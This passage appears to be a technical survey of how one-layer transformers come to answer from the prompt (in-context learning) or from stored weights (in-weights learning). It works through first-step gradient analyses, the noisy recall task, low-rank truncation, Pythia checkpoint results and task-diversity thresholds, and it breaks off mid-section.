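# Which a one-layer transformer learns first: information in the prompt or patterns stored in its weights

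## Background: answering from the prompt, answering from the weights, and the one-layer model

A transformer is a neural network that takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. The prediction can draw on the sequence the network is given, called the prompt, or on its weights, the numbers that training adjusted over many earlier sequences. Since about 2022, researchers have studied which of these two abilities develops first during training, whether it lasts, and how the training data determine both. Much of the mathematical work uses very small models, often with a single attention layer, because a person can still follow their training by hand.

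Given the prompt "Ada Byron smiled. Ada", a network could reasonably predict "Byron", which followed "Ada" earlier in the prompt, or "Lovelace", if its training text contained a lot of computing history. Predicting "Byron" is an example of in-context learning (ICL), which means answering from information in the prompt without changing the weights. Predicting "Lovelace" is an example of in-weights learning (IWL), which means answering from an association that training has stored in the weights, regardless of the rest of the prompt. Although ICL doesn't change the weights, the network has to acquire the ability to look up answers in the prompt through training, and "ICL is learned" when that ability appears.

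Real language models use both the prompt and patterns stored in their weights at once. Chen, Bruna and Bietti (2024), in *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning*, gave GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, the prompt "When Mary and John went to a store, John gave a drink to". The model's four most likely next words were "Mary", "them", "the" and "John". "Mary" comes from the prompt, while "the" doesn't appear there but often follows "to" in English.

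The distinction between the two is not always clear. For "Madrid is located in", the answer "Spain" is not in the prompt, so the fact must come from the weights, but the model can't retrieve it from the last word alone. Chen and colleagues count this case as in-context reasoning because the model has to combine "Madrid" with "located in", though by the definitions above it is at least partly IWL. Theorists mostly avoid the problem by inventing tasks in which the two sources are easy to tell apart.

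### The model, and one prompt traced through it

Write the prompt as tokens $z_1,\dots,z_T$ from a vocabulary of $N$ words, and let $x_t$ be the vector, or embedding, that represents position $t$. With the notation slightly simplified, the one-layer model of Chen and colleagues is

$$s_t = x_T^\top W_{KQ}\,x_t, \qquad a_t = \frac{e^{s_t}}{\sum_{r=1}^{T} e^{s_r}},$$

$$\xi = W_U\Big(\sum_{t=1}^{T} a_t\,W_V x_t \;+\; W_F x_T\Big), \qquad \hat p(k) = \frac{e^{\xi_k}}{\sum_{j} e^{\xi_j}}.$$

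The key-query matrix $W_{KQ}$ compares the last token with every position and gives each position a score $s_t$. A softmax turns the scores into attention weights $a_t$, which are positive and add up to one. The value matrix $W_V$ determines what an attended position contributes to the output. The feed-forward layer $W_F$, which is absent from some models, takes input only from the last position. Finally, $W_U$ converts the total into one score (a logit) for each word in the vocabulary, and a second softmax converts the logits into probabilities. Training lowers the cross-entropy loss, $-\log \hat p(y)$, where $y$ is the true next token.

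Other versions of the model arrange its parts differently. Nguyen and Reddy (2024), in *Differential Learning Kinetics Govern the Transition from Memorization to Generalization*, place a three-layer feed-forward network after the attention layer, so the network receives the last token plus whatever attention has retrieved. For their mathematical analysis, they simplify this to a sum of two separate logits, one from attention and one from the feed-forward network, which makes it similar to the equations above.

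Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (2023), in *Birth of a Transformer*, read the matrices as lookup tables. Random vectors in a high dimension $d$ are nearly perpendicular, with overlaps of order $1/\sqrt d$, so multiplying a matrix of the form $\sum_{i,j}\alpha_{ij}\,v_j u_i^\top$ by $u_i$ returns each $v_j$ with strength close to $\alpha_{ij}$. "After Ada, Lovelace" is one entry in such a table, and $W_F$ is a natural place to store it.

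Without the full stop, the example has four tokens: Ada, Byron, smiled, Ada. If each $x_t$ encodes only the token at its own position, the last "Ada" can easily match the "Ada" at position 1, but the value matrix is then applied to a vector that encodes only "Ada". The word to copy is "Byron", at position 2, and the vector there contains no information about the word before it. Adding position numbers to the vectors helps only if the name always appears in the same place.

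### Why the previous token goes into the embedding

Larger transformers solve this with an induction head, an attention mechanism that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it. It ordinarily takes two layers. A head in the first layer attends from each position to the one before and copies that token's embedding forward, so that position 2 carries "Byron, preceded by Ada". A head in the second layer matches the current "Ada" against "preceded by Ada" and outputs "Byron". *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, a 2026 paper, recovers these parts from the learned weights of a two-layer model without feed-forward layers. Training in that model concentrates on four directions in weight space, three for the induction head (attending to the previous token, matching, and reading out the answer) and one for the memorized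 association.

Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) prove in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* that one layer can do the same job only if $hmp$ grows at least in proportion to the prompt length $n$, where $h$ is the number of heads, $m$ the embedding dimension and $p$ the bits of precision. Two layers can do it with a fixed number of heads, a fixed dimension and about $\log n$ bits of precision, provided the alphabet has at most $n$ symbols.

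The proof uses a problem from communication theory. Alice has $k$ bits, Bob knows which one he wants, and only Alice may send a message. Since she doesn't know which bit he wants, she has to send at least $k$ bits. Sanford and colleagues turn this into a prompt of length $2k+1$. Alice's bits fill every second place, a question mark stands just before the bit Bob wants, and another question mark ends the prompt. The correct answer to the induction task is then the bit Bob wants. Each attention head's output is one sum divided by another, with a separate term for each position, so Alice can add up her own terms and send Bob only the totals, which takes some constant times $hmp$ bits. Since she has to send at least $k$ bits, $hmp$ can't be much smaller than $k$.

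This limit concerns what a one-layer model can represent, and it doesn't apply when the prompt is short and the model is large. But the gap between one and two layers still appears in training. Bietti and colleagues generated sequences in which most characters are followed according to Shakespeare's letter statistics, but a few "trigger" characters have a successor that changes from one sequence to the next. The model can store the usual successors in its weights, but it has to get the changing ones from the prompt. When every sequence used the same triggers, a two-layer model predicted the changing successors with over 99% accuracy after their first appearance, while a one-layer model reached around 55%.

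Theorists who want to keep a single layer therefore build the work of the first head into the input. In the two-layer construction of Bietti and colleagues, the previous-token head copies the earlier token into its own set of directions, where it does not interfere with the current one. Chen and colleagues take that over and simply define

$$x_t = W_E(z_t) + \widetilde W_E(z_{t-1}),$$

with one embedding for the current token and a different one, perpendicular to it, for the previous token. Nguyen and Reddy reach the same end by another route. Their data consist of items with labels, and they join each item to its label in one token, so that a match with the item brings the label along.

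The trick supplies part of the induction head, so the model doesn't have to learn it. In the two-layer experiments of Bietti and colleagues, that part seems to be the last that the model learns. A one-layer proof about how fast ICL develops therefore leaves out the time a real model takes to learn it.

The example works with the new embedding. Let $W_{KQ}$ contain one association of strength 4, between "Ada" as the current word and "Ada" as the previous word. Position 2 scores 4 and the other positions score 0, so position 2 receives $e^4/(e^4+3)$, about 95% of the attention. Let $W_V$ map every attended word to itself with strength 3, and let $W_F$ add 2 to the logit of "Lovelace" whenever the last word is "Ada". With a vocabulary of these four words, "Byron" gets probability 0.64 and "Lovelace" gets 0.28. If the true next word is "Byron", the loss is 0.44.

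If we set the key-query association back to zero and keep everything else, attention spreads evenly, a quarter to each position, and "Lovelace" leads with 0.46. "Ada" has 0.28, only because it occurs twice, and "Byron" has 0.13. The value matrix can still copy, but it copies the whole prompt at once.

### The first gradient steps

That second state resembles the start of training. First-step analysis computes the first one or two gradient updates exactly, to see which association the model learns first. Theorists usually start with all the trainable matrices at zero. Chen and colleagues argue that small random values in high dimension would behave much the same, because random directions hardly overlap with the ones that matter.

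At zero initialization the key-query matrix has no gradient. Attention decides how to mix the contributions of the different positions, and while the value matrix is zero every contribution is zero, so no change in the mixture alters the output. The formula that Bietti and colleagues derive for the gradient at $W_{KQ}=0$ makes this visible. In the notation above, with $u_k$ for the output vector of word $k$ and $\bar x$ for the average of the prompt's embeddings, it is

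$$\nabla_{W_{KQ}} L = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_k \big(\hat p(k)-\mathbf 1\{y=k\}\big)\,\frac1T\sum_{t}\big(u_k^\top W_V x_t\big)\;x_T\,(x_t-\bar x)^\top\Big].$$

Every term contains $W_V$. If $W_V$ is zero, so is the whole expression.

The other two matrices can move at once. All words start out equally likely, at $1/N$, and one step with learning rate $\eta$ gives

$$W_F = \eta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_k\big(\mathbf 1\{y=k\}-\tfrac1N\big)u_k\,x_T^\top\Big],\qquad W_V = \eta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_k\big(\mathbf 1\{y=k\}-\tfrac1N\big)u_k\,\bar x^\top\Big].$$

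The two updates differ only in their last factor. The feed-forward layer's update associates the right answer with the last token, so each training sentence in which "Lovelace" follows "Ada" strengthens the same entry. The value matrix's update instead uses an average over the entire prompt, in which each of the $T$ tokens has weight $1/T$.

That average still contains some information about the answer. When the task is to copy and the answer is word $k$, $k$ is certain to be in the prompt, while other words appear no more often than usual. The value matrix $W_V$ therefore picks up a weak tendency to map each word to itself. In a simplified task with $N$ equally likely answers, Bietti and colleagues find that the strength of this tendency after one step is about $\eta/(NT)$. The model's predictions are still close to random guessing, since it copies everything. But because $W_V$ is no longer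 zero, the key-query matrix has a gradient, and its next update can favour the position that follows the trigger. That update is scaled by the small factor $\eta/(NT)$, so the in-context route starts slowly even when nothing competes with it.

Experiments in the same paper support this order. Bietti and colleagues trained a simplified two-layer model and froze some of its matrices for the first 300 iterations. Training the key-query matrices did not help until the output matrix, which plays the role of $W_V$ here, had learned its associations. The output matrix could learn them on its own, while attention was still nearly uniform. When they trained all the matrices together, the model learned the usual letter statistics quickly and the in-context successors later.

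First-step calculations cover very little of the training run, and many assume unlimited data. They show which signal is strongest at the start, but not whether the early association persists or how long the slower one takes to catch up. The argument about the missing gradient also does not apply to a model that starts training with a value matrix from earlier work, because its attention can begin to change immediately.

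### How to measure the two abilities separately

Accuracy on ordinary training prompts can't distinguish ICL from IWL when both give the right answer. The usual solution is to run two tests, each of which removes one source of the answer. ICL is tested on novel items whose answers are in the prompt, since the weights store nothing about them, and IWL is tested on trained items whose answers are missing from the prompt.

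Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022), in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, established the experimental design that later work followed. They used Omniglot, a set of 1,623 handwritten characters from many alphabets, with 20 drawings of each. Each prompt contained eight labeled drawings, then a ninth for the model to label. During training, each character usually kept the same label. For the ICL test, they took two characters the model had never seen, showed four drawings of each, and randomly assigned the labels 0 and 1 for every prompt. They compared only the model's scores for those two labels, so chance accuracy is one half. For the IWL test, the ninth drawing was of a familiar character that did not appear among the other eight, and chance accuracy is usually 1 in 1,600.

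Nguyen and Reddy apply both tests to a one-layer model. Their training set has $K$ pairs, each a random vector with a label of $+1$ or $-1$, and they use $K$ to measure task diversity. Each prompt shows 100 of the pairs and then repeats one of their vectors without its label. They test ICL with new pairs, and IWL with a vector from the training set that has no copy in the prompt.

Small changes to these tests change what their scores mean. Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, kept the random 0 and 1 labels but attached them to characters from the training set. The stored label is then wrong, so a model can fail either because it has lost the ability to copy or because its stored answer outweighs the copied one. Chan and colleagues ran their test both ways and got similar scores. A low score on the IWL test may also understate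 what the weights contain, because a model trained only on prompts that include the answer has had no training on prompts without it. Singh and colleagues thought this was why their IWL scores climbed very slowly.

### The observations that prompted the theory

Chan and colleagues studied why language models learn from their prompts without being trained to, and found much of the answer in the training data. ICL grew stronger when the same characters recurred within a prompt (burstiness), when the number of characters rose from 100 to 1,600 and then, with rotated and mirrored copies, to 12,800, and when one character could have several labels. The same changes mostly weakened IWL. The two coexisted best when character frequencies followed a Zipf distribution with exponent 1, where an item's frequency is inversely proportional to its rank, roughly as with English words. Even then, the model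 memorized only the common characters. Recurrent networks, an older design without attention, never did better than chance on the ICL test when trained on the same data.

Those runs stopped at 500,000 steps. Singh and colleagues trained for longer, in most cases to 50 million steps, using a 12-layer model and prompts that always contained the answer. ICL rose to a peak and then faded, while IWL slowly increased and the training loss kept falling. This fading of in-context learning with continued training is called transience. It surprised people because copying already solved the task, so there was no evident reason for the model to replace it. Making the model deeper did not prevent transience, but penalizing large weights did, at least for as long as they trained. Later theory on one-layer models offers an explanation based on the different speeds of memorizing and copying.

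Whether a model relies on the prompt or its weights can also affect how it treats unfamiliar cases. *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights* (Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2022) reports that small transformers using information stored in their weights classified new cases by simple rules, based on the one feature that predicted the label, but classified them by overall similarity to the examples when using information from the prompt.

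### Three questions, and two meanings of "two-stage"

These experiments find opposite orders of learning, but their data differ in a way that matters. In the character sequences of Bietti and colleagues, the model learns stored statistics first and ICL follows. In the Omniglot runs of Singh and colleagues, ICL comes first and IWL replaces it. The character that follows a trigger in Bietti and colleagues' data changes with every sequence, so the model can't replace ICL with a stored answer. When an Omniglot character has a fixed label, the model can use either method throughout training.

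It helps to keep three questions apart:

- Which signal does the model learn first? First-step analysis addresses this, and so do test scores early in training.
- Which ability does the trained model keep? Only long runs, or a theory of the whole course of training, can settle that.
- Which answer wins when the prompt and the weights disagree? A model may possess both abilities and still have to output one word.

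The answer to one of these questions does not carry over to the others. In the experiments of Bietti and colleagues, the model learned the letter statistics first, but the finished model often followed the induction head when the two conflicted. It tended to follow the statistics instead when the retrieved character was already a likely successor according to those statistics.

The phrase "two-stage training" is similarly confusing. In a two-stage schedule, the model trains on one data distribution and then on another, as in pretraining followed by fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues, for example, first train a model on clean sequences and then continue training it on sequences in which a common distractor word sometimes replaces the right answer.

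Many proofs also proceed in stages, but with the data held fixed. Bietti and colleagues show that three gradient steps can produce an induction head if the first step updates only the second layer's output matrix, the second only that layer's key-query matrix, and the third only the first layer's key-query matrix. Ordinary gradient descent, by contrast, updates every matrix at every step. Updating them separately makes the algebra manageable, and the freezing experiments give some support for it, but in those experiments the two key-query matrices seemed to learn better together than one at a time.

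## A common next word against a word found in the prompt: the first gradient steps

Chen and colleagues designed a task to study the competition between "Mary" and "the" as the next word after "John gave a drink to". The task contains little besides this conflict, and they worked out how the first gradient steps affect it.

### The noisy recall task

The vocabulary has $N$ ordinary words and one generic token, $\tau$, which stands for "the". One of the ordinary words is the trigger, $q$, which stands for "to". Each sequence has its own target word, $\bar y$, chosen at random from the $N$ ordinary words. Whenever the trigger appears, the next token is the target with probability $1-\alpha$ and the generic token with probability $\alpha$. The token after any other word doesn't depend on the target. The sequence ends on the trigger, at position $T$, and the model has to predict the next token,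 which follows the same rule.

A sequence with the target $\bar y$ = "Mary" might contain "to Mary" twice and "to the" once before it ends on "to". The target changes between sequences, but the generic token $\tau$, here "the", stays the same. Predicting $\tau$ is therefore IWL, and predicting $\bar y$ is ICL. Chen and colleagues call $\tau$ "noise", although it is the only answer a model can give without using the rest of the prompt.

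With $N=65$ and $\alpha=0.5$, the values used in the experiments, a model that gives all 66 tokens the same probability has a loss of 4.19. If it learns to give $\tau$ probability one half and spreads the rest evenly, the loss falls to 2.78. The best possible prediction puts one half on $\tau$ and one half on the target, for a loss of 0.69. Storing the generic token therefore lowers the loss by 1.41, and finding the target lowers it by a further 2.09. If models first learned whatever lowered the loss most, they would learn ICL first.

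In their theoretical analysis, Chen and colleagues assume that the other words are equally likely and use the one-layer model from the background section, initialized at zero. The model's output is the sum of the logits from the feed-forward and attention layers, $\xi=\xi_{\text{ff}}+\xi_{\text{attn}}$, and either layer could store the rule "predict $\tau$".

### Theorem 1: one step from zero

Let the margin $\Delta(\xi)$ be the logit of $\tau$ minus the largest logit of any ordinary word. The model takes one gradient step on $m$ random sequences, with learning rate $\eta_f$ for the feed-forward matrix and $\eta_v$ for the value matrix. Then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

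$$\big|\Delta(\xi_{\text{ff}})-\eta_f\,\alpha\big|\;\le\;\eta_f\,O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{\ell}{m}}\right),$$

$$\Big|\Delta(\xi_{\text{attn}})-\frac{\eta_v}{N}\,\hat\alpha\Big|\;\le\;\eta_v\,O\!\left(\sqrt{\Big(\frac{1}{TN}+\frac{1}{N^2}\Big)\frac{\ell}{m}}+\frac{\ell}{m}\right),\qquad \ell=\ln\frac{2(N+1)}{\delta}.$$

Here $\hat\alpha=\alpha^2\hat q+\alpha(1-\hat q)$, where $\hat q$ is the share of generic tokens in the test prompt. That share is normally tiny, so $\hat\alpha$ is close to $\alpha$. The left-hand sides give the expected margins, about $\eta_f\alpha$ for the feed-forward layer and $\eta_v\alpha/N$ for attention, and the right-hand sides bound how far the margins from a random batch can deviate from these values.

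In this task the feed-forward layer's input is always the trigger. The gradient step changes each token $k$'s logit by $\eta_f$ times the batch average of $\mathbf 1\{y=k\}-\frac{1}{N+1}$. That average is about $\alpha$ for $\tau$ but only about $-\alpha/N$ for an ordinary word, which is negligible.

The value matrix, whose update uses the average of the whole prompt, learns "if word $k$ is in the prompt, predict $\tau$" for every $k$ at once. Each of these associations has a strength of only about $\alpha/N$, because each word makes up about $1/N$ of a typical prompt. At test time uniform attention takes an average over them, and an average of numbers near $\alpha/N$ is still about $\alpha/N$. (The proof leaves out the previous-token half of the embedding, which would add a term of about the same size.)

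So Theorem 1 compares two places to store the same association. It doesn't compare the generic token with the target. For that comparison, the useful quantity is the entry of the value matrix that copies an ordinary word to itself. From the averages in the proof, its strength after one step is

$$\eta_v\,\frac{(1-\alpha)^2-\alpha}{N^2}.$$

The $(1-\alpha)^2$ appears because the target occurs more often in its own prompt than other words do. The $-\alpha$ appears because the untrained model gives ordinary words too much probability, so the step pushes them all down. With $\alpha=0.3$, $N=65$ and equal learning rates, the copying entry is about 6,700 times smaller than the feed-forward layer's margin for $\tau$. With $\alpha=0.5$, the copying entry is negative, so the first step slightly discourages copying.

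The model learns the more valuable ability later because, before its attention is trained to pick out the right position, the only sign of the target is a small excess in the word counts.

### How much of this is sampling error?

Chen and colleagues identify noise in the gradients as a key reason why the feed-forward layer picks up the generic token. The table illustrates this numerically with the settings of their experiments, $N=65$, $T=256$, $\alpha=0.5$ and $m=512$. It also uses $\delta=0.05$ and a value of 1 for both learning rates and for the constants inside $O(\cdot)$, which the theorem leaves unspecified.

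| | Feed-forward layer | Attention layer |
|---|---|---|
| Margin for the generic token | 0.5 | 0.0077 |
| Upper bound on the error | 0.12 | 0.0175 |
| Sequences needed for the bound to equal the margin | about 32 | about 1,250 |
| Typical error of one matrix entry | 0.022 | 0.0004 |

Judging by the bounds, the feed-forward margin is safe because it is four times its possible error, while the error in the attention margin could easily exceed the margin itself. The number of sequences attention needs grows in proportion to $N$, up to a logarithmic factor, while the number the feed-forward layer needs grows only with that factor.

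But the upper bound of 0.0175 is larger than the typical error. Most of it comes from the term $\ell/m$, which allows for a prompt that consists almost entirely of one repeated word. This practically never happens with 256 words drawn evenly from 65. The last row of the table instead uses the variances, which are also in the proof. The typical error is about one eighteenth of the signal for attention and one twenty-third for the feed-forward layer, so the two are almost equally reliable at this batch size.

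To see why, suppose a test prompt contained every token equally often. Attention's logit for $\tau$ would then be exactly the feed-forward layer's logit divided by $N+1$, because the shares of all the words in a training prompt add up to one. This division would shrink the signal and the sampling error by the same factor.

The remaining difference is in size, which depends on the learning rates. If $\eta_v$ is $N$ times $\eta_f$, the factor $1/N$ disappears, and Chen and colleagues note that the value matrix can then predict the generic token reliably, given enough samples. Their experiments use plain stochastic gradient descent, which leaves the factor in place. Theorem 1 doesn't cover Adam, the usual optimizer for large language models, which scales each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients and could remove much of the factor.

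One step also has little effect in absolute terms, raising the probability of $\tau$ from 1.5% to about 2.4% with $\eta_f=1$. Later steps continue in the same direction. Chen and colleagues approximate each one by adding $\eta_f(\alpha-p)$ to the logit, where $p$ is the current probability of $\tau$. With the numbers above, $p$ passes 0.4 after twelve steps and then levels off towards 0.5.

Both layers contribute to the same prediction, so as $p$ approaches $\alpha$, the average error on $\tau$ goes to zero for both. The feed-forward layer learns the association first, which removes most of the gradient from which the value matrix could have learned it.

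### A feed-forward layer, or any direct route from the last token?

The feed-forward layer has an advantage in Theorem 1 because it receives the last token on its own. Other parts of a transformer can also receive it this way. *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens* (Im, Oh and colleagues, 2026) uses natural text to analyse models without feed-forward layers. In these models, a residual connection carries the last token's vector past the attention layers directly to the output matrix.

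Starting from very small random weights and taking $s$ steps with learning rate $\eta$, they find that each matrix stays close to a fixed statistic of the text times a growing multiplier:

- For the output matrix, the statistic is how often one word directly follows another, and the multiplier is $s\eta$.
- For the value matrix, the statistic combines those word pairs with longer-range co-occurrence, and the multiplier is $\binom{s}{2}\eta^2$.
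- For the key-query matrix, the multiplier is $\big(3\binom{s}{4}+2\binom{s}{3}\big)\eta^4$.

With prompts of 256 tokens, $\eta=1/256$ and one or two layers, the result covers ten steps. The multipliers are then 0.039, 0.0007 and 0.0000002. They apply to different statistics, so their ratios don't measure relative strength exactly, but the gaps are very large. The output matrix here plays the same role as the feed-forward layer in Chen and colleagues' work. Whichever part connects the last token directly to the output seems to learn first.

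### Theorem 2: where attention goes next

Theorem 2 applies after the feed-forward layer has stored the generic token. It assumes that the model already gives $\tau$ exactly probability $\alpha$ on every prompt, that the data are unlimited, and that $\alpha$ is at most about 0.38.

Once the model predicts $\tau$ correctly, its remaining errors are on ordinary words. The value matrix gradually learns to copy those words, which gives the key-query matrix a gradient. Attending more to a position lowers the loss if the word there is the answer, and the answer is much more likely to come right after a trigger than anywhere else.

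After one step, positions that follow the trigger have higher attention scores than the rest, by an amount of order $1/N^3$. Among these positions, those with an ordinary word score higher than those with $\tau$, by an amount of order $1/N^4$. This second difference arises because the feed-forward layer already supplies the right amount of $\tau$, so copying it would not help.

For $N=65$, these orders of magnitude are about $4\times10^{-6}$ and $6\times10^{-8}$, before accounting for the learning rate and the unknown constants. A single step of this size leaves attention almost uniform. The theorem gives the direction in which attention starts to move, but little information about how long attention takes to become useful.

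The limit on $\alpha$ comes from the copying entry above, which is positive only if $(1-\alpha)^2>\alpha$. The experiments use $\alpha=0.5$, so the theorem does not strictly apply to them.

A more serious limitation is that part of the explanation depends on the generic token being rare. Chen and colleagues also calculate how attention changes earlier, while the model still gives $\tau$ too little probability. At that stage the value matrix associates every word in the prompt with $\tau$, and frequent words more strongly than rare ones. In this data the generic token is rarer than an ordinary word, since it appears only after the trigger and then only some of the time. Positions that contain it therefore raise the logit of $\tau$ the least, and attention moves away from them. Chen and colleagues point out that the result reverses if the generic token is more frequent. "The" is the most common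 word in English, so this part of the explanation doesn't apply to it without a new argument.

A result on a different task supports the other claim, that attention learns only after the value matrix has learned something. In *Training Dynamics of Transformers on Unbounded Inputs*, Han and Ghoshdastidar (2026) train a one-layer model to recognize whether a string contains a particular symbol. Its trainable parts are the attention weights and a set of output weights that combine the value matrix with the final layer. Han and Ghoshdastidar prove that taking one gradient step on the attention weights, then training the output weights for any number of steps, fails for at least one symbol. Training succeeds with one step on the output weights, then one large step on the attention weights, then more training of the output weights.

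Han and Ghoshdastidar ran the same schedules on an in-context recall task adapted from Bietti and colleagues, this time from random initial weights. Accuracy was 26% when attention was trained first and 100% when the output weights were trained first. The order mattered less in a task where the model had four attention heads and had to detect two symbols at once. Training attention alone reached 94% there, against 93% for the three-phase schedule. Han and Ghoshdastidar suggest that with several heads, some random output weights already favour a relevant symbol, so attention has a usable gradient from the start. This can't happen with the zero initialization used in Theorems 1 and 2.

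### The two-layer experiment

Chen and colleagues tested this explanation on a larger model with two attention layers, each followed by a nonlinear feed-forward network. They generated the data using letter statistics from Shakespeare instead of drawing words uniformly. During training, half of the answers were generic.

Within about five steps the model predicted $\tau$ with probability close to 1, well above the correct 0.5. It learned to predict the target more slowly, and the probability of $\tau$ settled near 0.5. After the second feed-forward network was deleted from the trained model, without retraining, the model gave the correct target a probability of about 0.98. The second attention layer attended to the target and not to the generic tokens that also followed a trigger, as in Theorem 2, even though $\alpha$ was above 0.38.

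Deleting a layer after training shows where an association ended up, which may differ from where it first formed. They therefore also fed the trigger alone into the second feed-forward network during training and found that the network favoured $\tau$ from the early steps.

It is harder to predict which of the two feed-forward networks matters. Deleting the first one instead made this model predict $\tau$ with high probability. In a version whose second network was linear, deleting either one helped, but deleting the first helped more. A single-layer theory cannot explain which network matters.

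### Theorem 3: no feed-forward layer

Without a feed-forward layer, the value matrix has to handle both the target and the generic token. Theorem 3 describes how low-rank truncation can separate the two.

Any matrix is a sum of rank-one pieces, each mapping one input direction to one output direction. Low-rank truncation keeps the largest pieces and discards the rest. In 2023, Sharma, Ash and Misra found that truncating certain feed-forward matrices in language models improved the models' answers on some reasoning tasks. They called the method LASER.

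The theorem assumes that attention has already found the target and passed it on, so it concerns only the last part of the computation. It covers two ordinary words and $\alpha$ between 0.2 and 0.4. Starting from zero, the matrix of scores always has the form

$$W=\beta_1\begin{pmatrix}1\\-1\\0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\end{pmatrix}+\beta_2\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\\-2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&1\end{pmatrix},$$

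where the columns stand for the two possible targets and the rows for the outputs word 1, word 2 and $\tau$. The $\beta_1$ piece tells the two words apart. The $\beta_2$ piece is the same for both inputs and sets the level of the generic token.

Suppose $\alpha=0.3$ and training has reached $\beta_1=3$ and $\beta_2=-0.72$. For the first word, the scores are 2.28, $-3.72$ and 1.44, which give the word a probability of 0.70 and $\tau$ a probability of 0.30, matching the correct mixture. A truncated model that keeps only the $\beta_1$ piece, the larger of the two, has scores of 3, $-3$ and 0, which give probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05. As training time $t$ increases, the truncated model's probability for $\tau$ falls towards zero like $t^{-1/2}$, while the full model stays at the correct mixture.

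With more words, the generic token still occupies a single rank-one piece, but that piece may no longer be the smallest, so removing the smallest pieces can miss it. The effect was also weak in the full two-layer model. Without feed-forward networks, truncating the first layer's value matrix to 5% of its rank improved the predictions only a little, and reducing it to 1% ruined them.

### "The" before "Mary" in Pythia

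Pythia is a family of language models whose developers released checkpoints from throughout training. Chen and colleagues tested checkpoints of the one-billion-parameter model on 100 variants of the background section's sentence about Mary and John, using random names. From about step 10 to step 1,000, the model predicted "the". The correct name began to grow more likely after about 500 steps, but the model preferred it to both "the" and the other name only after about step 2,000.

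The late appearance of the name fits the theory well. The early appearance of "the" is weaker evidence, because a model that had learned only how common each word is would also predict "the" after any word. Chen and colleagues repeated the test with 30 prepositions and with 40 sentences that end in one, on three sizes of Pythia, and "the" again became the top prediction at around step 10. But "the" is likely to follow all of those prepositions. Distinguishing a stored "to the" from a general preference for "the" would require prompts ending in words that "the" seldom follows.

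They also applied low-rank truncation to Pythia-1B. At step 14,000, the correct name was 2.3 times as likely as "the". Truncating one feed-forward matrix in layer 11 (of 16) to 0.8% of its rank raised this ratio to 12.3. For the prompt "Madrid is located in", truncating a matrix in the last layer reduced the probability of "the" from 0.50 to 0.03 and raised that of "Spain" from 0.08 to 0.30.

These figures come from a search for the layer and rank that worked best on each task, so they show that a helpful truncation exists. They don't show that feed-forward layers in general hold only generic words. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, truncation raised the accuracy of Microsoft's Phi-3 model from 56.0% to 66.1% when the prompt contained one worked example. With eight examples, it lowered Phi-3's accuracy from 82.7% to 82.3% and Llama-3.1-8B's from 56.0% to 53.8%.

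*Bigram Subnetworks* (2025) looks for the stored word pairs more directly. It isolates small sets of weights in Pythia-1B that reproduce predictions based on the last word alone. At the final checkpoint, 82.1% of those weights are in feed-forward layers. That agrees with Chen and colleagues, though 82.1% is only moderately higher than the feed-forward layers' share of all the weights in the model's transformer blocks, which is about two thirds.

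The location of the bigram weights is harder to reconcile with the truncation results. The largest share is in the first feed-forward layer, whereas the truncations that suppressed "the" were in layers 11 and 16. Truncating a late layer may suppress a generic word without removing the weights that store it. The concentration in the first layer also appears when the search starts from a randomly initialized Pythia, so it may partly reflect the architecture rather than training.

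### Following the training to its end

Theorems 1 and 2 cover only the first gradient steps. In *One-Layer Transformers are Provably Optimal for In-context Reasoning and Distributional Association Learning*, Nguyen and Nguyen-Tang (2025) analyse training to convergence on a variant of the task. Every prompt in this variant contains the target after the trigger at least once, and $\alpha$ can take any value between 0 and 1. They prove that the loss approaches the best possible value, and that by the end of training the feed-forward layer favours $\tau$ while attention favours the target.

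The proof also works with a finite training set. With 2,048 sentences, $\alpha=0.5$ and a 5% chance of failure, the sampling term in the bound is only about 0.002, and it does not grow with vocabulary size.

The proof relies on training only one number, which multiplies a prescribed pattern in the key-query matrix. It fixes the value matrix to copy every word and sets the feed-forward layer's strength by counting how often $\tau$ is the answer in the training data. The layers' separate roles are therefore mostly built in from the start, and the proof doesn't establish that ordinary training would produce them.

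In experiments with unrestricted models, Chen and colleagues' one-layer softmax model, whose feed-forward layer receives only the last position, failed to reach the best possible loss within 2,000 steps, even without $\tau$. Adding attention's output to the feed-forward layer's input fixed this.

However, no unrestricted model could handle a target word that had never been an answer during training, and the loss on such words grew as training went on. This may be because Nguyen and Nguyen-Tang used only four target words, which appeared in a prompt only directly after the trigger. A model could find the answer by detecting which of the four was present, without matching the trigger to anything. This shortcut doesn't work in the original task, where any ordinary word can be the target and can also appear elsewhere in the prompt. But the original task therefore has no unseen target words, so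 a high score on it can't show whether the model would copy a word it had never had to predict.

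## Memorized labels against labels copied from the prompt: a race between two speeds of learning

Chen and colleagues' model has to store only one answer, the generic token, and does so within a few steps. Storing takes longer when the training data contain thousands of separate facts. Nguyen and Reddy study that case, using prompts that also always contain the answer, and find that ICL can come first. The outcome depends on the number of facts, the length of the prompts and, in borderline cases, the random initial weights.

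### The task and its threshold

Nguyen and Reddy's task has $K$ training pairs, each made up of an item, which is a random vector with 63 components, and a label, $+1$ or $-1$. Each prompt contains $N$ of these pairs, usually 100, and then repeats one of their items without its label. (In the previous section, $N$ was the vocabulary size.) The model can copy the label from the matching pair in the prompt or recall it from its weights. Both methods give the right answer on every training prompt.

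The feed-forward network (MLP) after the attention layer is 512 units wide. The model memorized the labels and never learned to copy when $K$ was well below 10,000, but learned to copy and did not memorize when $K$ was well above that. In the runs that learned to copy, accuracy on new items stayed at chance for a long time and then jumped to nearly 100%.

The value of $K$ at which the outcome switches is the task-diversity threshold, $K^*$. Nguyen and Reddy concluded that, in their model, the network copies labels above this threshold because it memorizes them too slowly. They had tested whether it runs out of room to memorize the labels, and concluded that it has enough.

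### Reducing attention to two numbers

The full model is still too complicated to solve, so Nguyen and Reddy replace it with a simpler one. The MLP receives only the unlabeled item $x_q$ and produces a logit $z_{\text{MLP}}$. The attention head produces a second logit,

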